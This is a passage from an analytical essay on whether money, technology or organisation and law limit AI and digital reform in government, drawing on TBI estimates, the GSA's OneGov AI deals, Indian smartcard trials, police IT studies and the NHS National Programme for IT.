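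How long the savings take to arrive matters just as much to a department with no spare money. In May 2024 the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty put the gain at £40 billion a year, or £200 billion over five years if the full saving starts on the first day. The July estimate allows for the time it takes to introduce the technology and gives a net gain of £15 billion over the first five years, which makes it the better figure for planning a budget for this parliament.

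The Tony Blair Institute describes its estimated net benefits as "only somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout. That is fair for the long run, since doubling the running cost would still leave £33 billion a year, but not for the first five years. A benefit-cost ratio of 1.8 to 1 on £20 billion of costs requires AI to save about £35 billion in that time. If the savings came half as fast and the costs stayed the same, the government would be £2.5 billion worse off after five years.

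So the Tony Blair Institute's case for AI is also a case for upfront investment. The institute and Faculty ask for money to link data across departments, run a few "exemplar" departments, buy computing power and pay AI specialists at least 75% of what private employers would. They differ from Re:State mainly on legacy systems, which they would connect first and replace more gradually.

The cost is also open to dispute. The institute's £20 billion covers AI across the whole public sector for five years, while PA Consulting estimated that digitising the NHS and social care alone would cost £21 billion over the same period. The estimates cover different work, though some of it may overlap. But a hospital that still keeps notes on paper would have to pay for digital records before it could use much of the AI, so the institute's figure, equivalent to £4 billion a year, looks low.

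### Asking a language model what language models can do

To find out which tasks AI could speed up, the institute started from O*NET, an American database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. Card recounts in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that the database lists about 20,000 work tasks, and that the institute wrote that relying on expert judgement for each would make the analysis "intractable". The institute instead had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judge the tasks.

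Critics found this absurd. The linguist Emily Bender told the news site 404 Media that the researchers might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball, according to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, an article on Consultancy.uk. Card noticed that OpenAI's own researchers had earlier scored the same kind of tasks with a mixture of GPT-4 and human judges. The institute had itself dismissed that approach, partly because such models are "mysterious" and "not deterministic". Others pointed to the institute's funding, including the journalist Aaron Bastani, who named its largest donor as Larry Ellison, executive chair of Oracle. Oracle would probably gain from a large public programme of AI and data centres.

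A spokesperson for the institute told PC Gamer, which had reported the criticism, that "we did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and that the method built on academic papers and empirical research. That reasonably answers the charge that the institute just asked a chatbot one question, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's scores were accurate.

Later work suggests that the results depend heavily on which model scores the tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Yin and others in which three leading models scored tasks with identical instructions, and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. For illustration, if a stricter model reduced GPT-4's estimate by that factor, the £41 billion would fall to about £11 billion, and the net saving to about £7 billion. Nothing shows that GPT-4's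 scores were too high, but an uncertainty of that size matters far more than any disagreement about the cost of the rollout.

Ledingham and colleagues used a better method for the British civil service. In the August 2026 version of their study, they took 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 real job advertisements, had eight models score each task, and checked the results against human judgements. They found that £7.5 billion of the £21.1 billion pay bill, or about 36%, was for work technically exposed to AI. They describe this as the scale of the exposed work, "not realized savings".

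Even if the government could turn all £7.5 billion into cash, that would be less than a fifth of the Tony Blair Institute's £41 billion. The rest would have to come from councils, schools, police forces and the NHS. DSIT found that councils, police forces and the NHS were behind central government in moving to the cloud.

The study also shows why it is hard to turn AI exposure into cash savings. Most of the variation in exposure (65%) is between tasks within the same job. A typical official has some tasks that AI could do and others that it couldn't, so removing the post would remove both. The team then simulated a redesign of 10,000 jobs using a language model. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, but checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, which used up all the time saved. Human managers might do better than the model, but they would have to decide deliberately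 how to use the freed time.

### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 estimates described what AI could do at the time. "This is the least able AI will ever be," wrote Tony Blair and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, that May, and they were right. GPT-4 answered one request at a time. OpenAI's September 2026 contract with the American government gives officials GPT-6 Astra, and in October Google began previewing AI agents for government services. An agent carries out a series of steps, such as finding a file, comparing it with a form and drafting a request for whatever is missing, without a person prompting each one. Ryan Palmer, who designs AI systems for the US government, argues that models now improve so quickly that a long trial may be out of date before it ends (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*).

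The Tony Blair Institute considered a scenario in which AI improves and could save a further 1% of working time each year, raising the total from 20% in 2024 to 22% in 2026. The 36% that Ledingham and colleagues found is much higher, but the two figures can't be compared directly. Civil servants do more office work than nurses or refuse collectors, and the share of a task that AI could perform is larger than the share of time it would save once somebody has checked the result. The scenario still looks cautious, given that AI moved from chatbots to agents in about two years.

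Better AI could reduce the benefit of extra funding by doing some of the preparation as well as the work itself. In the benefits office described earlier, preparation took five person-years. With only one assessor to spare, the office decided 71,250 claims in five years, compared with 105,000 if it had money for temporary staff. If an agent did four-fifths of the preparation, one assessor could finish the rest in a year. The office would then decide 57 claims a day in the first year and 90 a day in the next four, or 104,250 in all. Money for temporary staff would add only 750 decisions, compared with 33,750 when staff do all the preparation.

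This is the best version of the technology argument. It only needs AI to make the first year cheap enough for a department to get through on its existing budget, not to replace a million people. The four-fifths figure is invented, and it is optimistic for an office whose records sit in a legacy system that the agent can't reach. A later section discusses whether AI can also help replace such systems.

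### AI at a dollar an agency

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for American federal agencies, signed a series of "OneGov" deals with AI companies. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency, followed a week later by Anthropic's Claude for a "nominal fee of $1" and then by Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. If licence prices had been holding agencies back, cutting them to almost nothing should have changed a good deal.

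By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the OneGov deals, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). These figures don't show how many people used the tools, and use was already high before the deals. When Esnaashari and colleagues ran their survey in March 2025, five months before the first deal, 70% of their American respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 32% said their organisation had adopted AI. Most of these respondents worked for state or local government, so they are an imperfect guide to federal agencies. Still, the price of a licence doesn't seem to explain why the organisations were so far behind their own staff.

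GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. It doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated the figure. If the figure is the discount from the list price, much of it is money that agencies would never have spent, and it doesn't show whether they now do their work more cheaply.

The introductory prices were due to end on 30 September 2026, and the renewals went in different directions.

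| Supplier | Price in 2025 | Terms at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Payment by use at a 50% discount, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | A one-month extension, then payment by use at a 40% discount |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions of the existing deal, now to 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI also dropped a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Google extended its deal a second time in November, after the first extension had run out (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). So the almost free period is over for two of the three suppliers, and agencies pay more as their staff use the tools more.

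Usage-based pricing is awkward for a department with a fixed budget. The research firm Gartner warns that its costs are hard to predict because suppliers don't make clear how they count and charge for use. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, adds that a few heavy users can run up a large part of the bill (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Under the new arrangement, a benefits office whose assessors all took to the tool would still have succeeded, but it would also overspend unless it cut something else.

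Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, had expected trouble at renewal. She told an audience in August that most people stay with a tool because "it's just such a pain to migrate". She argues that agencies that have built months of work around one product can't easily refuse a higher price, so they should have settled the renewal terms while the tools were nearly free. The discounts of 40% and 50% suggest that GSA kept some bargaining power, although a discount means less when the supplier sets the list price.

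In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a free platform where agencies could try several models, and a year later it added a platform fee on top of the cost of use. Bracken reports that Palmer justified the fee mainly by pointing to the months that agencies save on procurement and security approval. GSA does what he calls the "boring work" once, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat it. Palmer was trying to sell the service, so he had reason to play up the problem it solves. But if agencies do pay the fee, that will suggest that approvals were harder to get than cheap software.

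### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

None of this shows that technology has improved a service run by a government that is short of money. The best experimental evidence that it has comes from India, where the technology was fingerprint readers and bank cards, not generative AI.

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied how the state of Andhra Pradesh paid two groups of poor people, pensioners and workers on a public works scheme that guarantees jobs to rural households. Payments were slow, and officials or middlemen stole part of the money. The state introduced smartcards linked to each person's fingerprints. A local agent working for a bank checked the fingerprint on a handheld device and paid out the cash in the village.

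The state agreed to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. The subdistricts still waiting for the cards served as the comparison group. This is a nearly ideal version of the test of movement from the first section, because chance alone decided which places got the new system first.

After two years, only about half of the payments in the subdistricts that went first used the new system. Even so, workers on the jobs scheme spent about a fifth less time collecting each payment, and their money came sooner and more predictably. Households' earnings from the scheme rose by about a quarter although the government spent no more on it, because the share that went missing fell by more than a third. The cards did not make it harder for people to get onto the scheme.

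The system was also cheap. The state paid the banks a 2% commission on payments, so little of the cost came upfront. For the jobs scheme in the study area, the cost was about $4 million a year. The time workers saved was worth about as much, and the reduction in theft was worth several times more.

This is a striking result for a poorly resourced state, and it counts against the view that money must always come first. But the state changed who handed over the money as well as how it checked identities, so technology alone does not explain the result. Within the new system, payments came faster even for people who had no card, which suggests that the new payment agents sped them up. The fall in theft was concentrated among people who did have cards, which suggests that the fingerprint checks reduced it. These comparisons within the new system were not random, so they are less certain than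 the main findings.

The same economists later ran a similar experiment in the state of Jharkhand, with much worse results. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) examines a programme with 15 million beneficiaries, in which poor households collect subsidised grain from licensed shops. The state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and again introduced it in random order. The check by itself did not reduce theft, and it made collecting the grain slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost 10% of their benefits, even though they were entitled to them.

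Jharkhand then used the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and sent the shops less. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount genuine beneficiaries received, because shopkeepers passed on part of the cut.

The fingerprint readers worked similarly in both states, but the rules for using them differed. Officials in Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card and used the technology mainly to get the full amount to those who had one. In Jharkhand, households had to pass a fingerprint check to get any grain, and those that failed had little recourse at the shop counter.

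## The case that organisation, law and incentives hold reform back

In Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, similar technology gave very different results under different rules. Those who take the third position think this is the normal pattern. They argue that even if a government chooses good software and pays for it properly, the service will disappoint if the approvals, contracts, staffing rules and incentives around it don't change.

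*New tech, old state*, a comment by the consultancy Public Digital on the British government's AI plans, sums up this case as "new tech + old state = same disappointment". It gives the example of nurses who wait 15 minutes to log in to their laptops. Someone who wants investment first could just as well blame underfunding for that wait, and much of the other evidence for this case is ambiguous in the same way.

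### How rules harden on the way down

Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, has made the argument most fully. Her paper *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) describes how a sensible law turns into an unworkable procedure. Lawmakers write a fairly flexible rule, and each layer of officials below them translates it into more specific instructions. Officials get more blame for a failure than for a delay, so each layer picks the stricter reading, and the people who do the work end up with no room for judgement.

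Her main example is a law on the security of federal computer systems. It lists about 300 security controls, and each team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its software. But several layers of managers have to approve each launch, any of them can block it, and few know enough to say which controls a system needs. Compliance officers also have a strong incentive to insist on the full list. Teams therefore implement all 300, which adds months or years and leaves less time for the testing that would make the software safer. With more money, the agency could hire people to complete the checklist faster, but much of it would still be pointless.

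Hiring goes wrong in a similar way. In 2017 a security researcher called Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The Pentagon's digital team wanted to hire him and he was keen to apply, but a personnel officer couldn't match the programming tools on his CV to the job description and rejected him. When the team asked personnel staff to talk to him, the staff advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly, and pay had nothing to do with the delay.

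Pahlka expected the same thing to happen to AI. President Biden's executive order required agencies to consult the public about their uses of AI, and federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average. Taken literally, the requirements would also have made the Postal Service let people opt out of the form of AI it has used to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Her forecast was never properly tested because the policy changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" on AI, according to the OECD's survey of government AI, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.

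Telling agencies to be less bureaucratic doesn't repeal any rules. Pahlka (2025) made this point about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, in her newsletter *Eating Policy*, arguing that lasting change comes from changing rules and procedures, not just ignoring them. In spring 2025 she also called for an end to the Paperwork Reduction Act, partly because agencies that had lost staff needed their remaining staff for more important work.

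By 2026, Jen Pahlka thought AI had made part of reform much easier. New Jersey has 7,119 pages of active regulations for unemployment insurance, and in the ChinaTalk interview *Jen Pahlka* she agreed that AI could help rewrite them. But it could not get the new version passed. "The binding constraint isn't the AI," she said. "It's our political system."

She gave two reasons why politicians leave such rules alone. Almost every bad rule benefits someone, who will defend it. Legislators also often agree on a programme's rules without agreeing on its purpose. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms while another wants it to hold down costs, and shortening the law would reopen that argument.

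### A signature in front of a registrar

DSIT's review gives several examples of laws that block online services. The law on registering a death, for example, typically requires a relative to sign the register in person at a register office.

Suppose each appointment takes 30 minutes and a registrar sees 12 families a day. An AI tool that fills in the entry from the medical certificate might cut the appointment to 20 minutes, so the registrar could see 18. Funding a second registrar would raise the number to 24. Either change would shorten the wait for an appointment, but the law would still require every family to attend in person.

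The Coronavirus Act 2020 temporarily removed the need to register a death in person by letting people do it by telephone. The requirement returned when that part of the Act expired in March 2022. Registrars already had telephones before the Act. Much else changed during the pandemic, so this is weak evidence, but it's hard to explain the switch to telephone registration by a new technology or a larger budget.

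The visit lets the registrar check who is reporting the death and correct mistakes. A permanent online service would need another way to do both, which might well cost money. So the law is the first constraint, and once Parliament changes it, funding or technology may become the next.

In another of DSIT's examples, a business applying for a new vehicle operating licence has to place a printed advertisement in a local newspaper. AI can write the advertisement in seconds, but the business still has to pay to print it. Local newspapers have an interest in keeping this rule and might defend it.

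AI can at least find such rules. San Franciscans voted in 2024 to simplify the city's many commissions, but a civil grand jury found that nobody had a full list of them. The municipal code and the resolutions of the city's Board of Supervisors run to 16 million words. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* describes an AI system that searches legal texts on this scale and compiles the relevant provisions. Stanford researchers have since worked with New York, California and Maryland to find outdated requirements, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul then issued an executive order to state agencies based on this work. How much technology has loosened the legal constraint depends on how much of the difficulty lay in finding the rules rather than in getting a governor to sign an order.

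Some legal barriers do not exist. Many American officials believe that the law forbids data scientists from assessing applicants for data science jobs, but it doesn't, and a pilot that let experts do so produced better hires. UX Magazine's *Friction is the Feature* discusses the American tax agency, where many people want to remove the fax machines but think a law prevents it. Nobody can find that law, and Pahlka doubts it exists. Officials could drop an imaginary rule like this without spending money, but somebody has to be confident enough to go first.

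### Why ministers prefer something they can announce

Hoskins attributes the neglect of this kind of work to politicians' incentives. A minister who launches an AI project gets immediate press coverage, but hardly anybody notices if the minister spends the money on cleaning up records, and the benefit may arrive under a successor. Ministers also have good reason to avoid blame, which makes them wary of trials that might fail. Hoskins thinks these incentives produce a bias towards "shiny projects" that do little for productivity.

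He doesn't regard it as a simple failing, because voters expect elected politicians to respond to their concerns. He advises public managers to work with the incentive. If the minister has promised shorter waiting times, a manager who wants to replace a records system should present the project as a way to achieve them, so that the minister has a reason to protect it.

Hoskins sets out twelve capabilities that he thinks public bodies need to benefit from AI. He drew them from research on innovation and checked them against successes and failures in government. A single organisation can control five of them, including learning from its mistakes and managing its suppliers. The other seven, which include co-ordinating research and maintaining the supply of trained people, need bodies that look after a whole sector, such as the National Police Chiefs' Council. Public bodies can grade themselves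 on each capability from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and "adequate" may be enough for a low-risk pilot.

This seems useful as a checklist, but when used as a diagnosis it has the weakness that Hausmann and colleagues saw in the long reform lists given to poor countries. It doesn't show a council with twelve things to improve which one matters most. The grades show where a body is weak, but not how many more cases it would clear if it improved.

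Budget rules can discourage officials from saving money. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, points out that American agencies often cannot keep what they save, while deadlines and penalties push them to spend their whole budget. When cloud computing became cheaper, she says, the government rarely saved money. The benefits office from earlier sections faces a similar problem with its AI tool, which was £300,000 a year cheaper to run than ten extra assessors. If the treasury takes back all of that saving, the manager gains nothing from success to offset the risk of failure. Letting the office keep half would cost the treasury £150,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the project would not otherwise happen.

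Lewis also imagines an AI tool that extracts data from the retirement files of federal employees. The files are on paper, underground, in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and somebody has to fetch them. If fetching a file takes 30 days and reading it takes five, even a perfect tool saves only five of the 35 days, or 14%. She uses this to argue for structural reform, but scanning the archive would also solve the problem, and scanning mostly requires money.

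Lewis's article and Pahlka's essay both appeared on the website of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where Pahlka is a senior fellow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two writers were unconnected.

### Five root causes

DSIT's review traces the weaknesses of British digital government to five root causes. Money could do a lot to fix some of them but very little to fix others.

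| Root cause | What DSIT found | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Organisations don't pay, promote or value leaders for improving digital services | Very little |
| Structure | 209 NHS hospital bodies and about 320 councils largely buy their own technology | Pay for shared systems, but not make anyone use them |
| Measurement | No consistent figures on quality, cost or risk | Pay for data collection, which is fairly cheap |
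| Talent | Half of digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019 | Raise pay, but not lift limits on staff numbers |
| Funding | New programmes take priority over upkeep | A lot, if departments can't divert it |

DSIT checked 18 central organisations and found that only four had a digital leader on their executive committee. All six of the large companies it listed for comparison, including Tesco and HSBC, had one. A committee seat costs almost nothing, so a shortage of money can't explain the difference. But a seat may not achieve much by itself, since the Department for Work and Pensions is one of the four and upkeep still takes most of its technology budget.

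The shortage of digital talent looks more like a money problem. Technical architects in the civil service earn £30,000 less than they would in the private sector, a gap of 36%. The gap is 35% for cyber security specialists and 10% for software developers. Departments fill the empty posts with contractors, who make up about 18% of the combined digital workforce but account for around 40% of its cost. They use contractors partly because headcount limits apply to permanent staff.

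Approval procedures waste some of the specialists' time. One organisation required staff to ask its digital and technology assurance board for a £90 software licence. The programme to replace the emergency services' radio network lost its funding when it lost a key supplier, and it needed a new business case even though the government had already accepted the case for it.

### What other governments find difficult

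The OECD found much the same obstacles in other countries. Nearly every function of government it examined had skills shortages, data problems, vague guidance, fear of risk and poor measurement of results. Inflexible laws, high costs and legacy systems were more of a problem in some functions than in others. Tax officials, for example, often stick to older rule-based software because tax law is so complicated.

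That ordering seems to favour the third position over the first, but the surveys behind it don't show which obstacle binds, because respondents could evidently name several. In a five-country survey by Salesforce, 60% of public-sector respondents named a lack of skills as a barrier, more than named any other. In a British survey by SAS, cost came first at 67%, with skills at 63% and legacy systems at 57%. Both companies sell software to governments.

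Data sharing is a clearer case. Governments already hold a lot of data, but the OECD found that approval to share it between agencies can take months and that officials are often unsure what the rules allow. DSIT heard of British bodies that would not share data back with the organisation that had supplied it. Some of the difficulty comes from incompatible computer systems, which money can fix, and the rest from officials who fear a leak or an error more than they value the benefit to another department.

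The OECD also describes an unnamed government's AI lab whose products have about 10,000 monthly users. The lab has a budget of around €17.5 million and spends about €3,500 a month on AI cloud services. Most of its costs are for staff, so the technology is evidently not what makes it expensive. Of the 27 posts the OECD lists, six are delivery managers, who deal with policy and bureaucracy so that the engineers don't have to. This staffing could count as a matter of either money or organisation, because the lab needs a budget to employ delivery managers but would need fewer of them if the bureaucracy improved.

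### Computers in American police departments

Most of the evidence so far consists of examples and opinions. The economists Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton (2010) tested the idea statistically by examining whether computers had made American police departments more effective, in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*.

The researchers assembled data that followed police departments from 1987 to 2003. This let them see how results changed as a department used computers more, which is more informative than comparing a well-equipped department with a poorly equipped one. They judged performance mainly by crime rates and clearance rates (the share of crimes that the police solve) and accounted for other influences on crime, as Nextgov's *Why technology is not enough* (2010) explains. They also had to allow for the possibility that departments buy computers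 because crime is already rising, which would make the computers look useless or even harmful.

Computers alone made no detectable difference to crime rates, clearance rates or other measures of productivity. Some made departments look worse, because better systems record more crime. Suppose a department records 800 crimes a year and solves 200, a clearance rate of 25%. If new software leads it to record 1,000 and it still solves 200, the rate falls to 20% even though the police are doing as well as before.

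The results were better where departments had also changed how they worked. The changes that mattered were those associated with Compstat, a method the New York police introduced in the 1990s, in which commanders regularly go through recent crime figures for their districts and answer for them. A simplified version of the test is

performance = a + b × IT + c × practices + d × (IT × practices)

where b is the effect of computers in a department that keeps its old practices, and d is the extra effect in one that has adopted the new ones. Garicano and Heaton's findings amount to a b of about zero and a positive d.

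In the first section's terms, computers and management were complements. This supports the third position against the view that technology works by itself. It doesn't show that organisation was scarcer than technology, since Compstat depends on up-to-date figures and might have achieved little in a department without computers. The departments that adopted the new practices also weren't chosen at random. Their chiefs may have been better managers in other ways, which could account for some of the gain.

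The technology was also much less capable than today's. A crime database has no effect until an officer consults it and acts differently. An AI agent that drafts a decision changes the work more directly, so b might no longer be zero. But the draft still goes to an assessor, and it saves little time if the rules require the assessor to repeat the whole job. In an earlier version of the study, from 2007, Garicano and Heaton found that departments with more computing had also become more administratively complex, a warning that new technology can create work as well as remove it.

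### Is capacity just money under another name?

Those who want investment first can reply, with good reason, that "capacity" mostly means enough capable people, and that governments lack them because they pay too little and limit hiring to save money. On that view, the third position restates the first, since low pay and headcount limits are both funding decisions.

Closing the pay gap for the public sector's permanent digital specialists would cost about £1.9 billion a year, based on DSIT's figures. The review gives pay gaps for eight digital roles, which average about 28%, so pay would have to rise by about 39% (1 / (1 − 0.28) = 1.39). The public sector has roughly 79,500 of these specialists, who cost £61,000 each. After the rise, each would cost around £85,000, still less than half the £182,000 for a contractor. Replacing all 17,500 or so contractors with permanent specialists at the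 new rate would save £1.7 billion.

The net cost is about £200 million a year, less than 1% of what the public sector spends on technology. This estimate is rough because it applies civil service pay gaps to the whole public sector, and assumes that government could fill every post and that no contractor is doing temporary work. Still, the state appears to spend nearly enough to employ its specialists at market rates. It spends the money on contractors because of the headcount limits and the bias towards capital spending described earlier.

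The critics are right that the Treasury imposed those limits to control spending, but for this part of the problem the rules are a tighter constraint than the total budget. A department that got its share of the £200 million but kept its headcount limit would still have to hire contractors. Without the limit, it could replace many of them with its own staff on its present total budget, provided it could also move money from capital to salaries.

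Pahlka doubts that pay is the main obstacle. She argues that agencies mostly need people who can use existing AI models, who are far more common than people who can build them. Agencies also need to understand their own operations. While she was working on California's unemployment system in 2020, a colleague told her that none of the department's 5,000 people understood how all its computer systems fitted together. The department had by then spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement, and a larger budget would probably have gone into the same purchase.

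Her argument works less well for organisations that have too few staff. In a later study of police technology, RAND, an American research institute, called IT a "force multiplier" and noted that its benefits depend partly on "the force available to multiply". The benefits office's AI tool adds 30 claims a day with 20 assessors, but would add only 15 with ten. Hoskins's own framework also relies on spare money and staff time for trying things out, which a department with a flat budget and rising demand doesn't have.

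The DVLA is probably the hardest case to reconcile with the view that organisation, law and incentives hold reform back. DSIT praises it for bringing its technology work in-house from 2015 and training its own specialists, and 13% of its digital staff are in or have completed its training programmes. Hoskins and Pahlka want governments to build this kind of capability. Yet the DVLA still had to postpone the red-rated repairs mentioned earlier because it lacked the money.

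## How large digital programmes have fared against their budgets

The DVLA had capable specialists but too little money. Governments have given other digital programmes large sums, but the organisations running them were less ready to use the money. If upfront money is the binding constraint, most of those programmes should have gone well.

### A typical project and an average one

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from American federal agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 firms, some of them consultancies with many clients. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case. A ratio of 1 means the project came in on budget.

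The median project cost what its managers had budgeted, and underspends were about as common as overspends. But the mean ratio of actual to budgeted cost was 1.8, and 2.1 for public-sector projects, because a few projects went far over budget. The worst, relative to its budget, was a small workflow tool budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The fitted curve is

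P(ratio > x) = (x / 2)^−1.3

for any x above 2. It implies that 41% of these projects cost more than four times their estimate and 12% cost more than ten times. Their average ratio works out at about 8.7.

This group contained 495 of the 4,677 projects, just over a tenth. It contributed about 0.92 to the overall mean of 1.8 (0.106 × 8.7), so the other projects must have averaged very close to 1.0. Nearly all of the average overrun therefore came from this group.

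This makes it hard to say what a digital project will cost. In the benefits office from earlier sections, connecting the AI tool cost £600,000 and paid for itself in two years. At 2.1 times that amount, the public-sector average, it would cost £1.26 million and take just over four years. If the office resembles the projects in the data, though, it will probably spend something like £600,000 rather than the average. It has about a one in ten chance of spending more than £1.2 million, and about a one in 80 chance of spending more than £6 million, which would take over 20 years to recover. A treasury that funds hundreds of such projects should expect several overruns of that size, which a single office can't easily insure itself against.

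Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one raises the cost of others. They simulated a system of 300 components, in which about half had no links and one had links to 75 others. They made a randomly chosen component go over budget and passed the overrun along the links. Over 5,000 runs, the total overruns again followed a power law. Because the researchers built the very uneven links into the model, it shows only that dependence could produce the pattern. If they are right, the riskiest projects in government are those that replace old systems many others rely on. People who want investment first are also keenest to fund these projects.

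They also found, less expectedly, that small projects were as likely as large ones to have extreme overruns in proportion to their budgets, and that the pattern of extreme overruns was much the same in federal agencies and in firms. The higher public-sector mean is therefore weak evidence that governments manage IT worse than companies do.

Keeping projects small still limits how much a government can lose on each one. The Australian Government reported in 2026 that the average budget of lower-confidence projects in its top tier had fallen from A$256 million to A$138 million in a year. The share of all its larger digital projects with good ratings had not changed.

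The true record is probably worse than these figures suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms, and the 29 that agreed may well have been the better managed ones. The researchers also had to leave out cancelled projects. Nor does a cost ratio show what a project delivered, so a project that spends its exact budget on half of the promised system still has a ratio of 1.

DSIT found that spending in Britain with companies that run technology for public bodies exceeded the value of their contracts by over 50% in 2023. Part of the excess came from public bodies changing what they had asked for, so not all of it was overrun in the usual sense.

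### What the ratings of British programmes measure

The British government rates its largest projects green, amber or red according to how likely they are to succeed. A red rating means that successful delivery appears unachievable, according to the official definition quoted by Highways Magazine. DSIT found, using data from March 2023, that only 9% of major technology programmes were green and that technology programmes were 60% more likely than other projects to be red.

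Both figures are less precise than they sound. "60% more likely" is a relative measure, so if 10% of other projects were red, 16% of technology programmes would be. DSIT counted only 32 digital programmes due to finish after mid-2025, so if the 9% refers to roughly that group, it means about three programmes.

The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees major projects, published the newest ratings. NISTA (2026) rated 15% of 189 projects green, 58% amber and 18% red at the end of March 2026, and exempted the rest. It found "no discernible trend" between categories of project over time, which is hard to reconcile with DSIT's 60%. The difference may be partly due to definitions, because DSIT included every programme with a significant digital component, while NISTA's technology category has only 22 projects and leaves out many others with large digital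 parts.

The ratings are also opinions about the future, often from the official in charge of the project. NISTA substitutes its own rating only if it has reviewed or actively supported the project in the previous six months. It says a red rating does not mean a project will fail, and a project can be rated red simply because it is at an early stage.

NISTA's cost figures are more useful for judging whether extra money pays off. Its 22 technology projects have a combined lifetime cost of £42.5 billion and expected benefits of £51.3 billion, or £1.21 for every pound. A 21% rise in the combined cost would eliminate the surplus. Lifetime cost includes years of running costs, which are probably easier to predict than the cost of building a system, and some benefits have no monetary value. But the margin is thin, given that one in ten projects of this type has cost more than double its budget.

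### The NHS National Programme for IT

In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, whose central aim was to give every NHS patient in England an electronic care record by 2010. It was the largest single IT investment Britain had made, and ministers strongly supported it. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006) put planned spending at £12.4 billion over ten years, but warned that this was a sum of contracts and forecasts, not a budget. The main contracts came to £6.2 billion. Local NHS bodies were to spend another £3.4 billion on things such as training and making their existing systems compatible.

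The programme started well in some ways. Officials signed all the main contracts within a year, whereas a single large private finance deal took 27 months on average. Competition between suppliers cut the winning companies' opening bids by £6.8 billion. Suppliers would be paid only for systems that worked, so they, rather than the taxpayer, would bear the cost of delays in writing the software. The auditors commended all this in 2006.

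They also noted problems that later became serious. Officials had left most consultation with NHS staff until they had bought the systems, partly to avoid raising expectations they might not meet. Some GPs feared having to give up software they already used. The department had not shown that the financial benefits would exceed the cost, but the Treasury had approved the spending because the main aim was better care.

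The programme had spent £6.4 billion by March 2011. The table compares the care records systems in the original contracts with those delivered, using figures from the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011).

| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts by March 2011 | Systems delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
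| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Reducing the number of systems saved little. In London, officials removed all 1,243 GP practices and the ambulance service from the contract and roughly halved the number of hospitals. This saved £73 million on a £1,021 million contract, or about 7%. The original plan was to install much the same system everywhere, but hospitals needed different things, and the department paid more to have the software tailored to each of them. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records by then was not value for money.

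Paying only for results protected the department less than the auditors had hoped, because the department and its supplier could disagree about what the result should be. Fujitsu, the supplier for the south of England, argued that officials kept adding requirements and should pay for them. The department replied that most of these were repairs needed to make the system usable. It ended the contract in 2008, and its legal costs over the next four years came to £31.5 million, according to a UK parliamentary committee report. The replacement supplier agreed to deliver 35 of the region's original 90 systems for £454 million.

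Other parts of the programme worked. The department spent about £2 billion on national systems, including a broadband network and a way for hospitals to share X-rays. These were almost complete by 2011, and most were useful. They probably went better than the care records partly because a hospital can join a network without changing how its doctors write notes.

In its final accounts, the health department forecast total costs of £9.8 billion and benefits of £10.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* found that the benefits were very uncertain, with about two-thirds still to come after March 2012. By then the programme had cost £7.3 billion and produced £3.7 billion of benefits, according to Computer Weekly's *Costs of NPfIT significantly greater than benefits, says Department of Health*.

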